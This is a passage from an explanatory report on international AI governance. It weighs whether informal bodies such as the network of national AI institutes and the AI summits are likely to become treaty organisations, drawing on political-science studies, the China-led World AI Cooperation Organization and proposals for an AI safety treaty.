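They then compared each organisation with itself over time, so that permanent features such as its region could not explain the result. In their main model, organisations with open-ended contracts gained about 0.14 more policy areas per year than those with closed contracts. Where there were no protests, each extra policy area was associated with about 0.014 points more delegation. Multiplying the two gives organisations with open-ended contracts an advantage of only about 0.02 points of delegation per decade. This rough calculation suggests that the process takes decades, which is slow compared with AI development.

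The founders might have chosen an open-ended contract because they already intended the organisation to grow. Lenz and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the founding members' earlier shared history. Countries that once had the same colonial ruler or belonged to the same state are more likely to sign open-ended contracts, and the contract's effect on policy areas remained in this test. The method works only if shared history affects growth solely through the contract. To support that assumption, they look at the three organisations that changed their contracts, which is a small sample.

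The members' political regimes also matter. Lenz and colleagues call an organisation democratic if its members' average score on a standard democracy index is above 0.5, and they measure public controversy by news reports of protests against the organisation. In democratic organisations without protests, 5.8 additional policy areas were associated with about 0.07 points more delegation. When there were around 30 protest reports a year, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Protests did not weaken the effect in organisations whose members were mostly not democracies.

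Most members of the network of AI institutes are democracies, so a public backlash could slow its growth too. But the effect of a backlash is less certain for AI, because the protests of recent decades mostly defended national sovereignty against international bodies, whereas people who fear AI may want an international body to have more power. Lenz and colleagues acknowledge that controversy could in principle increase delegation, though it has mostly hindered it.

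Growth can also come from imitation. *Institutional pioneers in world politics* finds that delegation grew faster in regional organisations that had closer contact with the European Union (EU). As in the later study, the contract mattered, since only organisations with open-ended contracts responded when the EU's own institutions gained authority.

### From more delegation to a treaty

The 41 organisations in the study by Lenz and colleagues were included only if they already had a written constitution or convention, a formal structure and at least 30 permanent staff. The study therefore shows how a body with a founding contract gains authority, but not how an informal body gets such a contract. Lenz and colleagues note that a change in delegation usually requires treaty reform. Their organisations had a treaty to reform and a procedure for reforming it, while an informal body would have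 to negotiate a treaty from scratch.

Even among these established organisations, delegation did not always grow. It stayed the same in six and fell overall in two, including CERN, the European physics laboratory.

The contracts also give reason for caution about AI bodies. Lenz and colleagues classify the European Space Agency's contract as closed because it limits cooperation to space research and technology for peaceful purposes. The network's mission statement, which sets four priorities on research and testing, resembles that contract more than a promise of ever closer union. If the pattern carries over to informal bodies, the network belongs with the slower-growing group. The summits are freer, because each host can choose a new theme, but their members have not committed to a long-term purpose that would push them to add tasks.

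Delegation can also grow without a founding treaty. *Informal organizations over time* (*Cooperation and Conflict*, 2024) examines why member states increase delegation to informal organisations. The increase is puzzling because, as the study points out, one of the main attractions of an informal design is that it limits how much authority members can delegate. A government that helps expand such a body's staff weakens that limit.

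This kind of growth may remove the need for a treaty rather than bring one closer. If members can hire a director, agree on a budget and hand over new tasks through ordinary decisions, they have less reason to spend years negotiating a convention. Supporters of informal bodies also haven't always seen them as a first stage. According to *Back to Basics* (Daugirdas and Linos, 2023), people in the early 2000s promoted flexible networks and small coalitions as alternatives to slow, bureaucratic international organisations.

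The growth mechanisms also have little effect on the legislators who have to approve a treaty. Meetings build trust among the officials who attend them, and joint tests teach technical staff how to work together, but legislators gain none of that trust and may care more about sovereignty or cost. Some informal bodies have become treaty organisations despite this obstacle. But a government has to decide to take the body's case to its legislature, and the daily work of testing models doesn't force it to.

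### The AI versions of the argument

Belfield applies the gradual view to AI in five phases that lead to an International AI Agency:

1. National AI institutes evaluate the next generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes build systems to share data and conduct joint tests and research.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on safeguards, including thresholds at which a model's risks would require action.
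4. Governments start to monitor compliance, at first by checking whether companies have published the policies they promised, and later by testing ways to monitor them remotely.
5. Auditors inspect data centres, for example to check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring features on AI chips.

The early phases rest on the same reasoning as Abbott and Snidal's pathways. Critics of the comparison with nuclear energy object that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. Belfield replies that evaluations will produce the missing evidence, so governments can start testing before they agree.

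Events since then fit the first half of the sequence better than the second. The institutes have run three joint exercises and published common guidance, but the summits moved away from safety and from concrete commitments. Belfield suggested giving the summits a permanent secretariat to continue work between meetings and follow up on companies' promises, but they still had none by December 2026. Progress slowed when governments, and not just their technical staff, had to make commitments.

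Anne Bouverot, who led France's preparations for the February 2025 Paris summit, made a more ambitious proposal that also failed. Belfield reports that she called for the summit to launch a World AI Organisation that would define binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. The summit produced a declaration instead.

Belfield's main precedent is the IAEA. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. They are now extensive, and 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to the agency. This is good evidence that an international body can start with narrow powers and expand them. But governments had created the IAEA by treaty before it wrote any safeguards, and the regional organisations also grew after being created by treaty.

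Belfield separately proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. In addition to habit and trust, this would give governments a strong material reason to join, which the present network lacks. But it would require the countries that control the chip supply to agree on a common policy, so it assumes much of the political agreement that gradual growth is supposed to produce.

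Wallach and colleagues, who want less from the informal stage, propose five components for governing AI internationally, including an observatory to inform policymakers and a set of tools for certifying that organisations meet standards. They think only one, a body with limited powers to enforce global standards, would need a treaty. They would also prefer a treaty for the observatory, but argue that governments should not wait for one, because a later treaty could build on whatever already exists. Their claim is modest and fairly persuasive. They give governments a reason to start informally, without predicting that a formal body will follow.

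The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts formed in October 2023, also took a staged approach. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), left a stronger international agency for later, if the risks grew. On this view, growing risks would trigger formalisation, and years of cooperation would at most prepare for it. The members served in a personal capacity and the report records a majority consensus, so no government has promised to act if the risks reach a certain level.

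Waiting to negotiate until AI is clearly more dangerous would also leave governments without an agency while they agreed on a treaty text and brought it into force. Even the mine-ban convention, a quick one, took well over a year to enter into force once its text was finished.

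## The view that informal bodies stay informal because governments want them to

Many scholars doubt that informal bodies are on their way to becoming treaty organisations. They argue that governments choose an informal body because it comes without a treaty, and keep it informal for the same reason. On this view, a lack of staff and legal duties does not mean that a body is young or unfinished, and a treaty would require members to give up what they like about it.

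The classic argument for this view is Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991). Lipson concludes that most informal bargains "are simply not the beginning of a more inclusive process of cooperation". Governments make them for a limited purpose and expect to revise or drop them. Many of his examples are one-off deals, and a body that meets every year has more chance to develop than an exchange of letters. But most of his reasons apply to bodies too, and Vabulas and Snidal give similar reasons to explain why states work through groups such as the G20.

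### What governments would give up by signing a treaty

Informal bodies can act quickly. The AI institutes, for example, needed one meeting to rename their network. Treaties take longer because negotiators write them in detail and legislatures then have to approve them. According to Lipson, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete. SALT II, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, took seven years and failed to win the US Senate's approval.

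Negotiating a treaty also takes effort long before it brings benefits. A minister who puts political effort into an AI convention may be out of office before it enters into force, whereas a communiqué is ready by the end of the summit.

The need for ratification can deter governments from even drafting a treaty. Around 1991 the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, abandoned the idea of a treaty on competition policy because it would have been too complicated and would have needed approval from both Congress and the Community's member states. They discussed regular meetings and exchanges of information instead. Lipson points out that informal agreements shift power from legislatures to executives. A treaty would therefore reduce the control of the ministers who would have to propose it.

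Governments also choose informal agreements because they are easier to keep secret. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 through letters and oral promises. The Americans agreed, among other things, to remove outdated missiles from Turkey and Italy. They kept that part especially informal because it could have damaged their standing in NATO.

Secrecy can also go wrong. After the Second World War, West European governments helped the United States restrict exports to the Soviet bloc but asked it to keep their help secret. The US Congress, unaware of their help, passed a law to cut off aid to allies that didn't cooperate.

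Vabulas and Snidal describe this advantage more broadly as control over who gets information. An informal body can exclude outsiders or invite them in, as France did when it invited AI executives to lunch with the G7 leaders. The AI institutes used the same freedom when they withheld the names of the models in their cybersecurity tests. Under a treaty, governments would have to decide in advance who may see what, and companies and intelligence agencies would have strong views about giving an international secretariat details of a model's dangerous abilities.

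Flexibility matters most when governments cannot tell who will gain from a rule. OPEC members set their production quotas informally because the oil market changes quickly, even though their economies depend on the quotas. A government that accepted a legal limit on the size of AI models might find two years later that the limit held back its own companies and helped a rival's. So the less certain governments are about the technology, the more exceptions they will demand in a treaty.

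Governments also want to keep control of the work. According to Vabulas and Snidal (2020), informal bodies let states organise without giving up autonomy to a supranational entity. A permanent secretariat would have its own experts and its own views about what the body should do next. Members can avoid this by rotating the chair or borrowing staff from an existing organisation, as the informal AI bodies do. A treaty that created an independent staff would remove that protection, so governments might refuse that part even if they accepted the rest.

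Finally, an informal deal has fewer consequences for other disputes. Lipson notes that governments that do not recognise each other can make informal arrangements on trade or extradition without implying recognition, whereas a formal treaty would imply it. Rival governments could likewise compare methods for testing AI informally without conceding anything about export controls on chips, but would find it harder to keep the two issues separate in treaty negotiations.

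These obstacles are enough to make a treaty unattractive even to members who value the body. Vabulas and Snidal add that trying to formalise a working informal arrangement can damage it, and that some members may support an informal body to prevent a stronger one. A government that wanted no binding rules on AI could join a voluntary forum and praise it for that reason.

However, Vabulas and Snidal think that informal bodies can become more formal. States face the choice between informal and formal arrangements repeatedly, and a group may need more structure when its members become hard to organise. Their example is English football, where clubs agreed on common rules in 1863 but kept arguing about them. The Football Association grew out of this process and became a limited company in 1903.

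Kenneth Abbott, whose work with Snidal supports the gradual view, has also helped explain why governments might keep choosing informal bodies. In *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance*, Abbott and Faude (2021) group informal bodies with networks of officials and public-private partnerships as "low-cost institutions". These are easier to create, run, change and leave than treaty organisations, which makes governments more willing to set up new ones. The events of autumn 2026 fit this pattern. Governments announced a bilateral dialogue and a Paris declaration within about two months and gave neither any staff. Abbott and Faude accept that low-cost institutions are poorly suited to creating and enforcing binding commitments.

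### Roger's rival explanation

The reasons so far explain a body's form by the problem it has to solve. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that these functional explanations leave out domestic politics and power.

He starts with who handles the problem inside each government. Independent agencies, such as securities regulators, prefer informal bodies because a treaty would bring legislators, lawyers and diplomats into their work. Elected politicians and the departments they control tend to prefer treaties, which carry more prestige at home and are harder for the next government to undo. But they settle for an informal body when too many people in their own country could block a treaty. In the 1940s, for example, opposition in the United States to a planned International Trade Organization led policymakers to build up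 the GATT instead.

Agencies that want to keep their cooperation informal don't always succeed either. American and European antitrust agencies had done so for years, but in the 1980s trade officials and foreign ministries became more involved, and they were much more willing to take antitrust to a formal organisation. It reached the WTO's agenda, although developing countries resisted and it did not last there.

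Governments then bargain over the form. If they all want the same thing, as the central banks and regulators behind the Basel Committee did, they have little to argue about. If they disagree, whichever government is happiest with the status quo, or can most easily act without the others, has the advantage. European governments may have preferred a more formal trade organisation than the GATT, but they had to follow the United States.

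Roger tested this on 90 organisations that 25 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, created between 1950 and 2005. He identified the members of each delegation and scored each person +1 if they came from an independent agency and −1 if they did not. He then averaged the scores for each country and weighted each average by the size of the country's economy, a rough measure of bargaining power. Suppose one country sends only independent regulators and another, with an economy a third as large, sends only diplomats. The score would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1), or +0.5, meaning that independent agencies mostly led the talks. He also weighted an index of domestic veto points, where opponents can block a policy, by economic size.

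The table compares each explanation's predictions with his results. The figures show how much a typical increase in each factor (one standard deviation) changed the probability that an organisation was informal, with the other factors held constant.

| Factor | Predicted effect on informality | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agencies lead the talks | More likely (Roger) | Up about 20 percentage points |
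| Many domestic veto points | More likely (Roger) | Up about 13 points |
| Members could gain by cheating | Less likely (functional) | Down about 15 points |
| Need for secrecy | More likely (functional) | Down about 9 points |
| Uncertainty about the future | More likely (functional) | No clear effect |
| Need for speed | More likely (functional) | No clear effect |
| Many members | Less likely (functional) | No clear effect |
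| Wide range of issues | Less likely (functional) | No clear effect |

Roger found little support for three of the usual reasons for informality. Uncertainty and speed made no clear difference, and bodies that needed more secrecy were less likely to be informal, though the secrecy result is statistically weak. But his measures of all three are crude. For instance, he treated any organisation concerned with security or monetary matters as needing secrecy, and he coded uncertainty by subject area. With only 90 cases, he could also have missed real effects.

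The result on cheating supports the functional view, so the evidence is consistent with both explanations. Roger regards the functional view as incomplete rather than wrong. His sample leaves out organisations with members outside the 25 countries. He doubts that his mechanisms work the same way in autocracies, which limits how far his results apply to any AI body that includes China.

### When each explanation would expect a change

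Roger studied the form governments chose at the start, not later changes to it. But if his reasoning also applies to formalisation, its predictions differ from those of the functional account.

Under the functional account, a body should formalise when its problem changes. The rules may become settled enough to write down, the membership may outgrow informal meetings, or cheating may become more tempting. Under Roger's account, a body could formalise even if its problem stayed the same, because politicians might take over from an agency, an election might remove the people blocking a treaty, or a powerful government might change its mind.

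Suppose the AI institutes learned that one country's developers had hidden dangerous test results. The functional account predicts pressure for a treaty with inspections. Roger's reasoning predicts such a treaty only if ministers take charge and can get it approved at home. If officials kept control, they might tighten their informal arrangements instead, partly to keep politicians out.

The AI bodies don't fit Roger's categories well. Technical staff run the network of institutes, which suggests a preference for informality, but many of the institutes belong to government departments and are much less independent than a central bank. The American institute, for example, changed its name and stated aims to match its government's policy. The summits fit even less well, because heads of government attend them and Roger would expect such leaders to favor treaties. Domestic opposition and the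 wishes of powerful states better explain why the summits have produced only declarations.

Biedermann and Stephen, in *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, focus mainly on powerful states. They describe binding commitments as concessions that strong governments make to weaker ones in return for support. A government that can get its way without that support has little reason to make them. The United States has helped create informal groups such as the G7, and China has helped create others such as the BRICS. Estimates put the number of active informal bodies at more than 200.

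Deadlock in formal organisations also encourages governments to work around them. Russia's veto prevented the UN Security Council from acting on the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In April, Ukraine's supporters set up an informal group to coordinate military aid. Its members are 57 states and the EU. This suggests that if governments could not agree on an AI treaty, some would form a smaller group rather than wait for the others.

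### The case for an AI network

*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) is the most direct reply to the September 2026 appeal for tighter control of frontier AI. Komaitis supports the appeal's demands for mandatory testing, common standards and incident reports, but has doubts about a new international institution. He argues that governments lack the ability to examine advanced models without relying on the companies that make them, and that a central body would leave most countries dependent on someone else's assessment.

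He takes internet security as his model. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was badly coordinated. A coordination centre followed in the United States, but it did not become a world authority. Countries, companies and universities set up their own response teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect them. Each team could handle incidents close to where they happened and still warn the others.

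Komaitis wants national and regional AI institutes to work in a similar way. An evaluator in Nairobi might notice a risk in a local language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. If the institutes used common methods, other countries could check and reuse their results. His proposal would build on the existing network of AI institutes.

Komaitis accepts that AI is much more concentrated than the internet, and this weakens the comparison. A response team that learns of a software flaw can usually protect its own network, but an AI institute that finds a dangerous ability in a foreign company's model needs that company or its government to act. Internet security teams also want to stop the same attacks, while AI companies and their governments may gain by keeping test results from competitors.

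Komaitis's network would also need some central functions. He calls for controlled access to models and for accreditation, which would let institutes prove they can handle frontier systems safely. Somebody has to decide which institutes qualify, and companies have to trust the decision. The internet has such organisations, including ICANN, a non-profit corporation with its own staff and budget that coordinates domain names. So his arguments are good reasons not to put all the expertise in one place, but weaker reasons to have no formal organisation at all.

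### Whether the technology would outrun a treaty

Another common objection is that AI changes too quickly for treaty law. Lipson lists rapid technological change among the conditions that make treaties unreliable, because an unexpected advance can turn a fair bargain into a lopsided one. For example, the institutes' joint tests moved from conversational models to AI agents within a year, so a treaty that prescribed the earlier tests could have been out of date before enough states had ratified it.

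Yet governments have signed many treaties about military technology. Lipson explains that American and Soviet negotiators limited their agreements to known weapons, chose terms that each side could verify, and set fixed periods. Weapons took years to build, and each side could watch the other's programmes, so both could predict fairly well what they would give up under a treaty. AI models change much faster than missiles did. Detailed treaty rules would be better suited to large data centres, which take longer to build and are harder to hide than a new model.

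Negotiators have other ways to make a treaty flexible, such as withdrawal clauses and temporary exemptions. They could also put the organisation and its procedures in the treaty and leave the technical tests to later decisions. AI's rapid development is a strong argument against writing today's tests into a treaty, but a much weaker one against founding an organisation that can update them.

Vague informal texts also have a drawback. *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution* (Verdier, 2015) models two countries that face a series of cases. In each case, one country can gain if the other gives way, and the country that gives way loses less than the other gains. The countries cooperate if their agreement makes clear whose turn it is to gain, but if it doesn't, both claim the benefit and neither gets anything.

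Suppose one country gains 3 points and the other loses 1, so together they gain 2. An agreement that settles 80 per cent of cases is then worth an average of 1.6 points per case, while one that settles 20 per cent is worth 0.4. Verdier's real example is the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members seem to have agreed about shipments to Iran and North Korea but left others, such as those to Pakistan, unclear. An AI declaration that promises to act on "serious" risks will likewise achieve little if each government decides for itself which risks are serious.

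### What informality cannot do

The main objection to this view as a whole is that it considers the advantages and disadvantages of informality at only one moment, though they change over time. Informality is attractive while members are exchanging methods and making easy promises, but it becomes a handicap when they need to rely on each other to make sacrifices.

Verdier calls this the dilemma of informal governance. Treaties take a lot of time and effort partly because governments are showing that they mean what they promise. A government that has consulted its ministries and won over its legislature has given its partners evidence of commitment that a communiqué can't provide. Governments that avoid this effort by staying informal can't give their partners that evidence.

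Supporters of informal bodies often answer that like-minded governments have little reason to cheat, but Verdier finds this incomplete. Governments that agreed completely would hardly need to cooperate, because each would do the right thing anyway. And when promises are easy to make, a government that intends to cheat can make the same ones as a government that doesn't.

His own solution is the freedom to change partners. If one government stops cooperating, the others can turn to another partner, so no government can exploit them for long. Informal cooperation can then last even among governments that are mildly tempted to cheat.

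This explains quite well why the network of AI institutes works without a treaty. The other institutes could carry on with joint tests without the United States. But they could not replace it in an agreement to limit dangerous AI development, because it has so much of the world's AI computing power. The United States could not replace China in such an agreement either. Countries would also be more tempted to cheat, since one that secretly broke the limit could gain a lasting lead.

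Inspection raises the same problem. Members of an informal body can invite each other's experts into a data centre, but the host can withdraw the invitation when it has something to hide. Governments that wanted to rely on inspections would need the host to accept a right of entry in advance, usually through a treaty. This fits Roger's finding that organisations are less often informal where members could gain by cheating.

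Scholars disagree about how great-power rivalry affects the choice between formal and informal bodies. Biedermann and Stephen expect it to produce more informal groups, as strong states avoid constraints and work around deadlocked organisations. Verdier finds that, over two centuries of security cooperation, states used informal instruments more when they could change partners, as in the Concert of Europe and after the Cold War. They relied more on formal ones when the great powers were divided into rigid blocs. His evidence is correlational and comes only from security. If the pattern also holds for AI, a firm division between an American and a Chinese bloc would give governments more reason to want treaties, at least within each bloc.

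However, governments may not make credible promises even when they are needed, because the states with the most to gain from cheating may also be powerful enough to refuse a treaty.

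## The view that formal bodies are founded by a new treaty

Governments that want a treaty organisation can negotiate a treaty with whichever states are willing and let others join later, without waiting for an informal body to become formal. Supporters of this route think waiting is a mistake, since some members of an informal body joined only because it could not bind them.

An informal body usually decides by consensus, so one unwilling member can stop it from becoming more formal. Suppose nine of the ten members of the network of AI institutes wanted a treaty and the United States did not. The nine would struggle to convert the network, but they could sign a separate treaty among themselves. They could choose its purpose, its first members and the number of ratifications it needed to take effect. Their legislators would also have a text to vote on, which joint testing does not provide.

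The mine-ban convention's supporters left the established disarmament talks, where any state could block a decision, and wrote their own treaty in about a year. The IAEA was also founded by a new treaty and did not grow out of an informal body. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and its statute entered into force in July 1957.

Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argues for a new AI treaty in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), on the grounds that only a treaty can provide binding safety standards and a way to monitor compliance. Expert bodies can recommend rules but cannot compel anyone to follow them. Campaigners have even less authority. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, but no regulation followed.

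Huang accepts that treaty negotiations are slow and that members of the IAEA often reach deadlock. Huang therefore proposes a framework convention, with later protocols for more demanding tasks. A facility for evaluating frontier models, for example, could have its own protocol and voting rules. Huang also admires a rule in the 1944 convention on civil aviation that requires a country to notify the aviation agency when it departs from an international standard, which lets other countries see who follows the rules even without sanctions.

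### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has pursued a formal AI body through a new treaty. Its government proposed a global AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The foreign ministry presented the plan as a response to developing countries that wanted a larger share of AI's benefits, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). No country had formally announced that it would join before 29 states signed the founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

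The first signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, and did not include the United States, Canada or Australia. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists twelve Asian states, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and ten African states. It also names Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela in Latin America, and three non-EU states in Europe, Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

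Eight more countries followed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By mid-November the official count of founding members had reached 38, according to *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily.

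China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first signatory to do so. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Kazakov's report for the Russian news service Vesti, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. The Russian decree instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China is the treaty's custodian and keeps the record of who has joined.

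At least two of the 38 signatories had therefore approved the agreement at home by early December. The Chinese government's summary of the agreement does not give the number of ratifications needed for it to enter into force, so it does not show how close the organisation is to starting work. In mid-November, Economic Daily still described the organisation as being set up.

The agreement defines the body as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It also covers the organisation's principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to Sun and Zhou (2026) in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

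The planned work is much less ambitious than the legal form. Sun and Zhou describe three tasks:

- helping countries build their own AI capacity, through training, technical cooperation and joint research
- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encouraging shared open-source projects
- supporting the UN's role in AI governance, including the Global Digital Compact

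None of these tasks involves inspecting data centres or penalising governments. According to the report, membership will not place "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. The agreement's stated aims include safe AI, but the tasks are more like a development agency's than a regulator's.

The Shanghai agreement succeeded where Anne Bouverot's proposal for a World AI Organisation with binding standards had failed, partly because China asked far less of its partners and offered them practical help, such as training for officials. A government that wanted this training had little to lose by signing.

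The Shanghai case is therefore good evidence that a determined state can found a treaty organisation quickly, without starting from an informal one. But it offers little evidence of how long governments would need to agree on a treaty with inspections. Even the IAEA, which began with narrow safeguards, took more than three and a half years to go from a proposal in a speech to a statute in force.

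### How soft law can obstruct hard law

The case for a new treaty is stronger if informal bodies make a treaty less likely. Shaffer and Pollack explain how this could happen. They describe hard and soft law as antagonists that rival states can use against each other.

In the dispute over genetically modified food, the United States wanted countries to justify import restrictions with scientific evidence of risk, while the European Union wanted more room for precaution. A WTO agreement in force since 1995 favoured the American approach. It also made the Codex Alimentarius, a set of voluntary international food standards, more important, because the WTO presumes that a country whose measures conform to those standards is following WTO rules.

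The European Union also supported the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty of 2000 that allows countries to restrict imports of modified organisms when the science is uncertain. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European restrictions at the WTO, the European Union cited the protocol in its defence. In 2006 a WTO panel declined to apply the protocol because not every WTO member had joined it. The panel faulted the European delays but avoided ruling on whether the products were safe. Shaffer and Pollack conclude that the conflict made the voluntary standards harder to negotiate and the binding trade rules less clear.

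An informal AI body could obstruct a treaty in similar ways. A government that opposed binding rules on testing could argue that the network of AI institutes already covers testing, and suggest waiting for its next guidance. The network would then be a rival venue to treaty negotiations, even if its own staff wanted a treaty.

A weak forum can also relieve political pressure by giving leaders something to announce. The Paris declaration of November 2026 did not repeat the September appeal's call for an international institution, but a voter worried about AI could easily have taken the declaration as an answer to that appeal.

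Delay benefits whoever is ahead. Suppose a company plans to train a much larger model within a year. Every month of talks without a binding limit helps that company, and its government too if the government wants a national lead. The government gains from the delay even if it does nothing to sabotage the talks.

However, this argument is hard to prove, because nobody can observe the treaty that governments would have signed without the informal body. The American and European governments would have disagreed about genetically modified food even without voluntary standards. And if the United States rejects global governance of AI outright, closing the network would not change its position. Soft law is more likely to keep undecided governments from signing a treaty, because it gives them an easy alternative.

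A new treaty organisation can also become a rival venue. The Shanghai organisation could publish guidance on safe AI that differs from the network's, and governments and companies could then follow whichever guidance was less strict. Shaffer and Pollack's theory gives more reason to expect conflict between the two bodies than cooperation, because China leads the Shanghai organisation and American allies make up much of the network.

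### A treaty that would use the existing institutes

A new treaty could also give legal powers to an existing informal body. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would do this for a network of national AI institutes. Governments would negotiate the treaty, but the institutes would carry out much of its work.

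The treaty would impose extra duties only on models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Auditors would examine these models, their developers' information security and how the developers manage risk. The network would oversee the audits and could use their findings to pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

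Computation is a convenient trigger because it needs large numbers of specialised chips, which come from few suppliers and are hard to hide. It also tends to rise with a model's abilities. But Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals set the limit anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need an audit under a limit of 10²⁴ but not under one of 10²⁵, which the EU's AI Act uses to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk.

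The right limit also changes over time, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. One proposal would have governments review the limit at least once a year in Geneva. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest it might need revising every couple of months. Treaty amendments could not keep up with that pace, so governments would have to let some body change the limit without a new round of ratification, as the EU's AI Act does by delegating the task to the EU AI Office. The treaty would also need a rule on whether to count the computation that developers use after the main training run, because researchers disagree about this.

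The power to pause development would be the largest change for the institutes. They can currently test models and publish guidance, but their network cannot give orders to a company. Each government would probably need to pass a law giving its institute access to developers and making a pause enforceable.

The institutes would also have to make that decision on uncertain evidence. The UK's institute stated in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that the results are easier to interpret when a model does badly. A model that can't answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them still might not be able to help a beginner make a weapon.

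The treaty's practical effect would therefore depend on whether the institutes had to show that a model was dangerous or developers had to show that it was safe. In the first case, a developer could continue while the evidence was ambiguous. The campaigners Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", so ambiguous evidence would be a reason to stop.

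Governments would also have to decide who could order a pause. If only the American institute could stop an American company, the other members would gain little assurance. If the network could decide by majority vote, the United States would have to accept that foreign institutes might halt work in one of its most valuable industries. China has no institute in the network, so the treaty's founders would have to admit a Chinese institute or leave Chinese developers outside the system.

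Even so, the proposal has a practical advantage over an entirely new agency. A treaty that used the institutes could start with some common methods and with specialists who already know how to test models. Other proposals in the review would create a central laboratory to develop the most powerful models itself, which would require far more money, staff and trust.

### A treaty without the leading AI states

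A coalition can found an organisation without the most powerful countries, but its treaty may not bind the countries that matter most. If every country except the United States accepted a limit on frontier AI, the limit would not cover most of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers.

How serious this is depends on what the organisation does. The Shanghai body can train officials in Laos or Togo without American help, but it could not verify a worldwide limit on AI training without that help, even if China gave it the power to inspect Chinese data centres. A small coalition can share research or protect whistleblowers, because its members benefit from doing so even if no one else does.

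Supporters of new treaties often reply that the mine-ban convention also started without the major powers. The comparison only partly holds. A country makes its people safer by clearing its own minefields, even if a rival keeps its mines. But if it stops developing a powerful AI system, it might fall behind a rival that continues, and its people would still be exposed to the risks of the rival's system.

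A smaller coalition could put pressure on outsiders, for example by requiring foreign companies to meet the treaty's safety standards before selling in its markets. This would work best if the coalition included large markets that the companies depend on. It would work only for models that companies want to sell abroad, so a government could still develop a dangerous model for its own military or intelligence agencies.

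Starting without the leading states can also make it harder for them to join later. The founders choose the seat, the purpose and the voting rules, and latecomers have to accept those choices or ask for changes. The United States would have to join a body that China proposed and now hosts. A coalition of middle powers might face less suspicion in Washington and Beijing, but it would have fewer resources to offer its members.

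### The blurred line between founding and growing

New treaties often draw on earlier informal work. At the launch in Shanghai, Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China had also used the city's annual World AI Conference to present the plan and bring its supporters together. But the 2023 initiative was a statement of Chinese policy, and the conference had no fixed membership of governments. No intergovernmental body turned into the new organisation, although ideas and contacts carried over from the earlier work.

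In other cases much more carried over. When governments created the WTO in the 1990s, they incorporated the text of the GATT into its rules and arranged for the GATT's secretariat to become the WTO's. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on trade in hazardous chemicals, made binding a voluntary procedure that two UN agencies had run since 1989, and the same agencies then provided its secretariat. Each treaty has a precise legal date, but the people who worked under it would have noticed that much stayed the same.

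Supporters of gradual growth can fairly cite such cases, since the earlier work gave negotiators tested rules and experienced staff. Supporters of founding can reply that none of that work became binding until a group of governments decided to write a treaty. For AI, the two routes differ in practice over whose consent is needed. The United States could block a decision to turn the network of AI institutes into a treaty organisation, but it could not stop other governments from copying the network's published guidance into a treaty of their own.

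## How often informal bodies have become treaty organisations

Governments have seldom turned an informal body into a treaty organisation. Of the 149 informal bodies that Vabulas and Snidal traced between 1815 and 2017, 15 had gained a treaty, and only 11 of those had a permanent secretariat as well. Most of the other 134 were still meeting informally.

This is the best available base rate, meaning the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way. But it covers groups of leaders and ministers, and several choices about what to count raise or lower it.

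### How Vabulas and Snidal found the 149

They started with the 2019 edition of the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a directory of non-profit international bodies, and kept those that met their three conditions. They then checked lists of military alliances and global summits, searched diplomatic sources and asked experts. Finding one body often led them to another, as the G7 led them to the G20.

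Only three of the 149 date from the nineteenth century. The number began to grow quickly in the 1980s and kept growing after the number of formal organisations levelled off in the 1990s.

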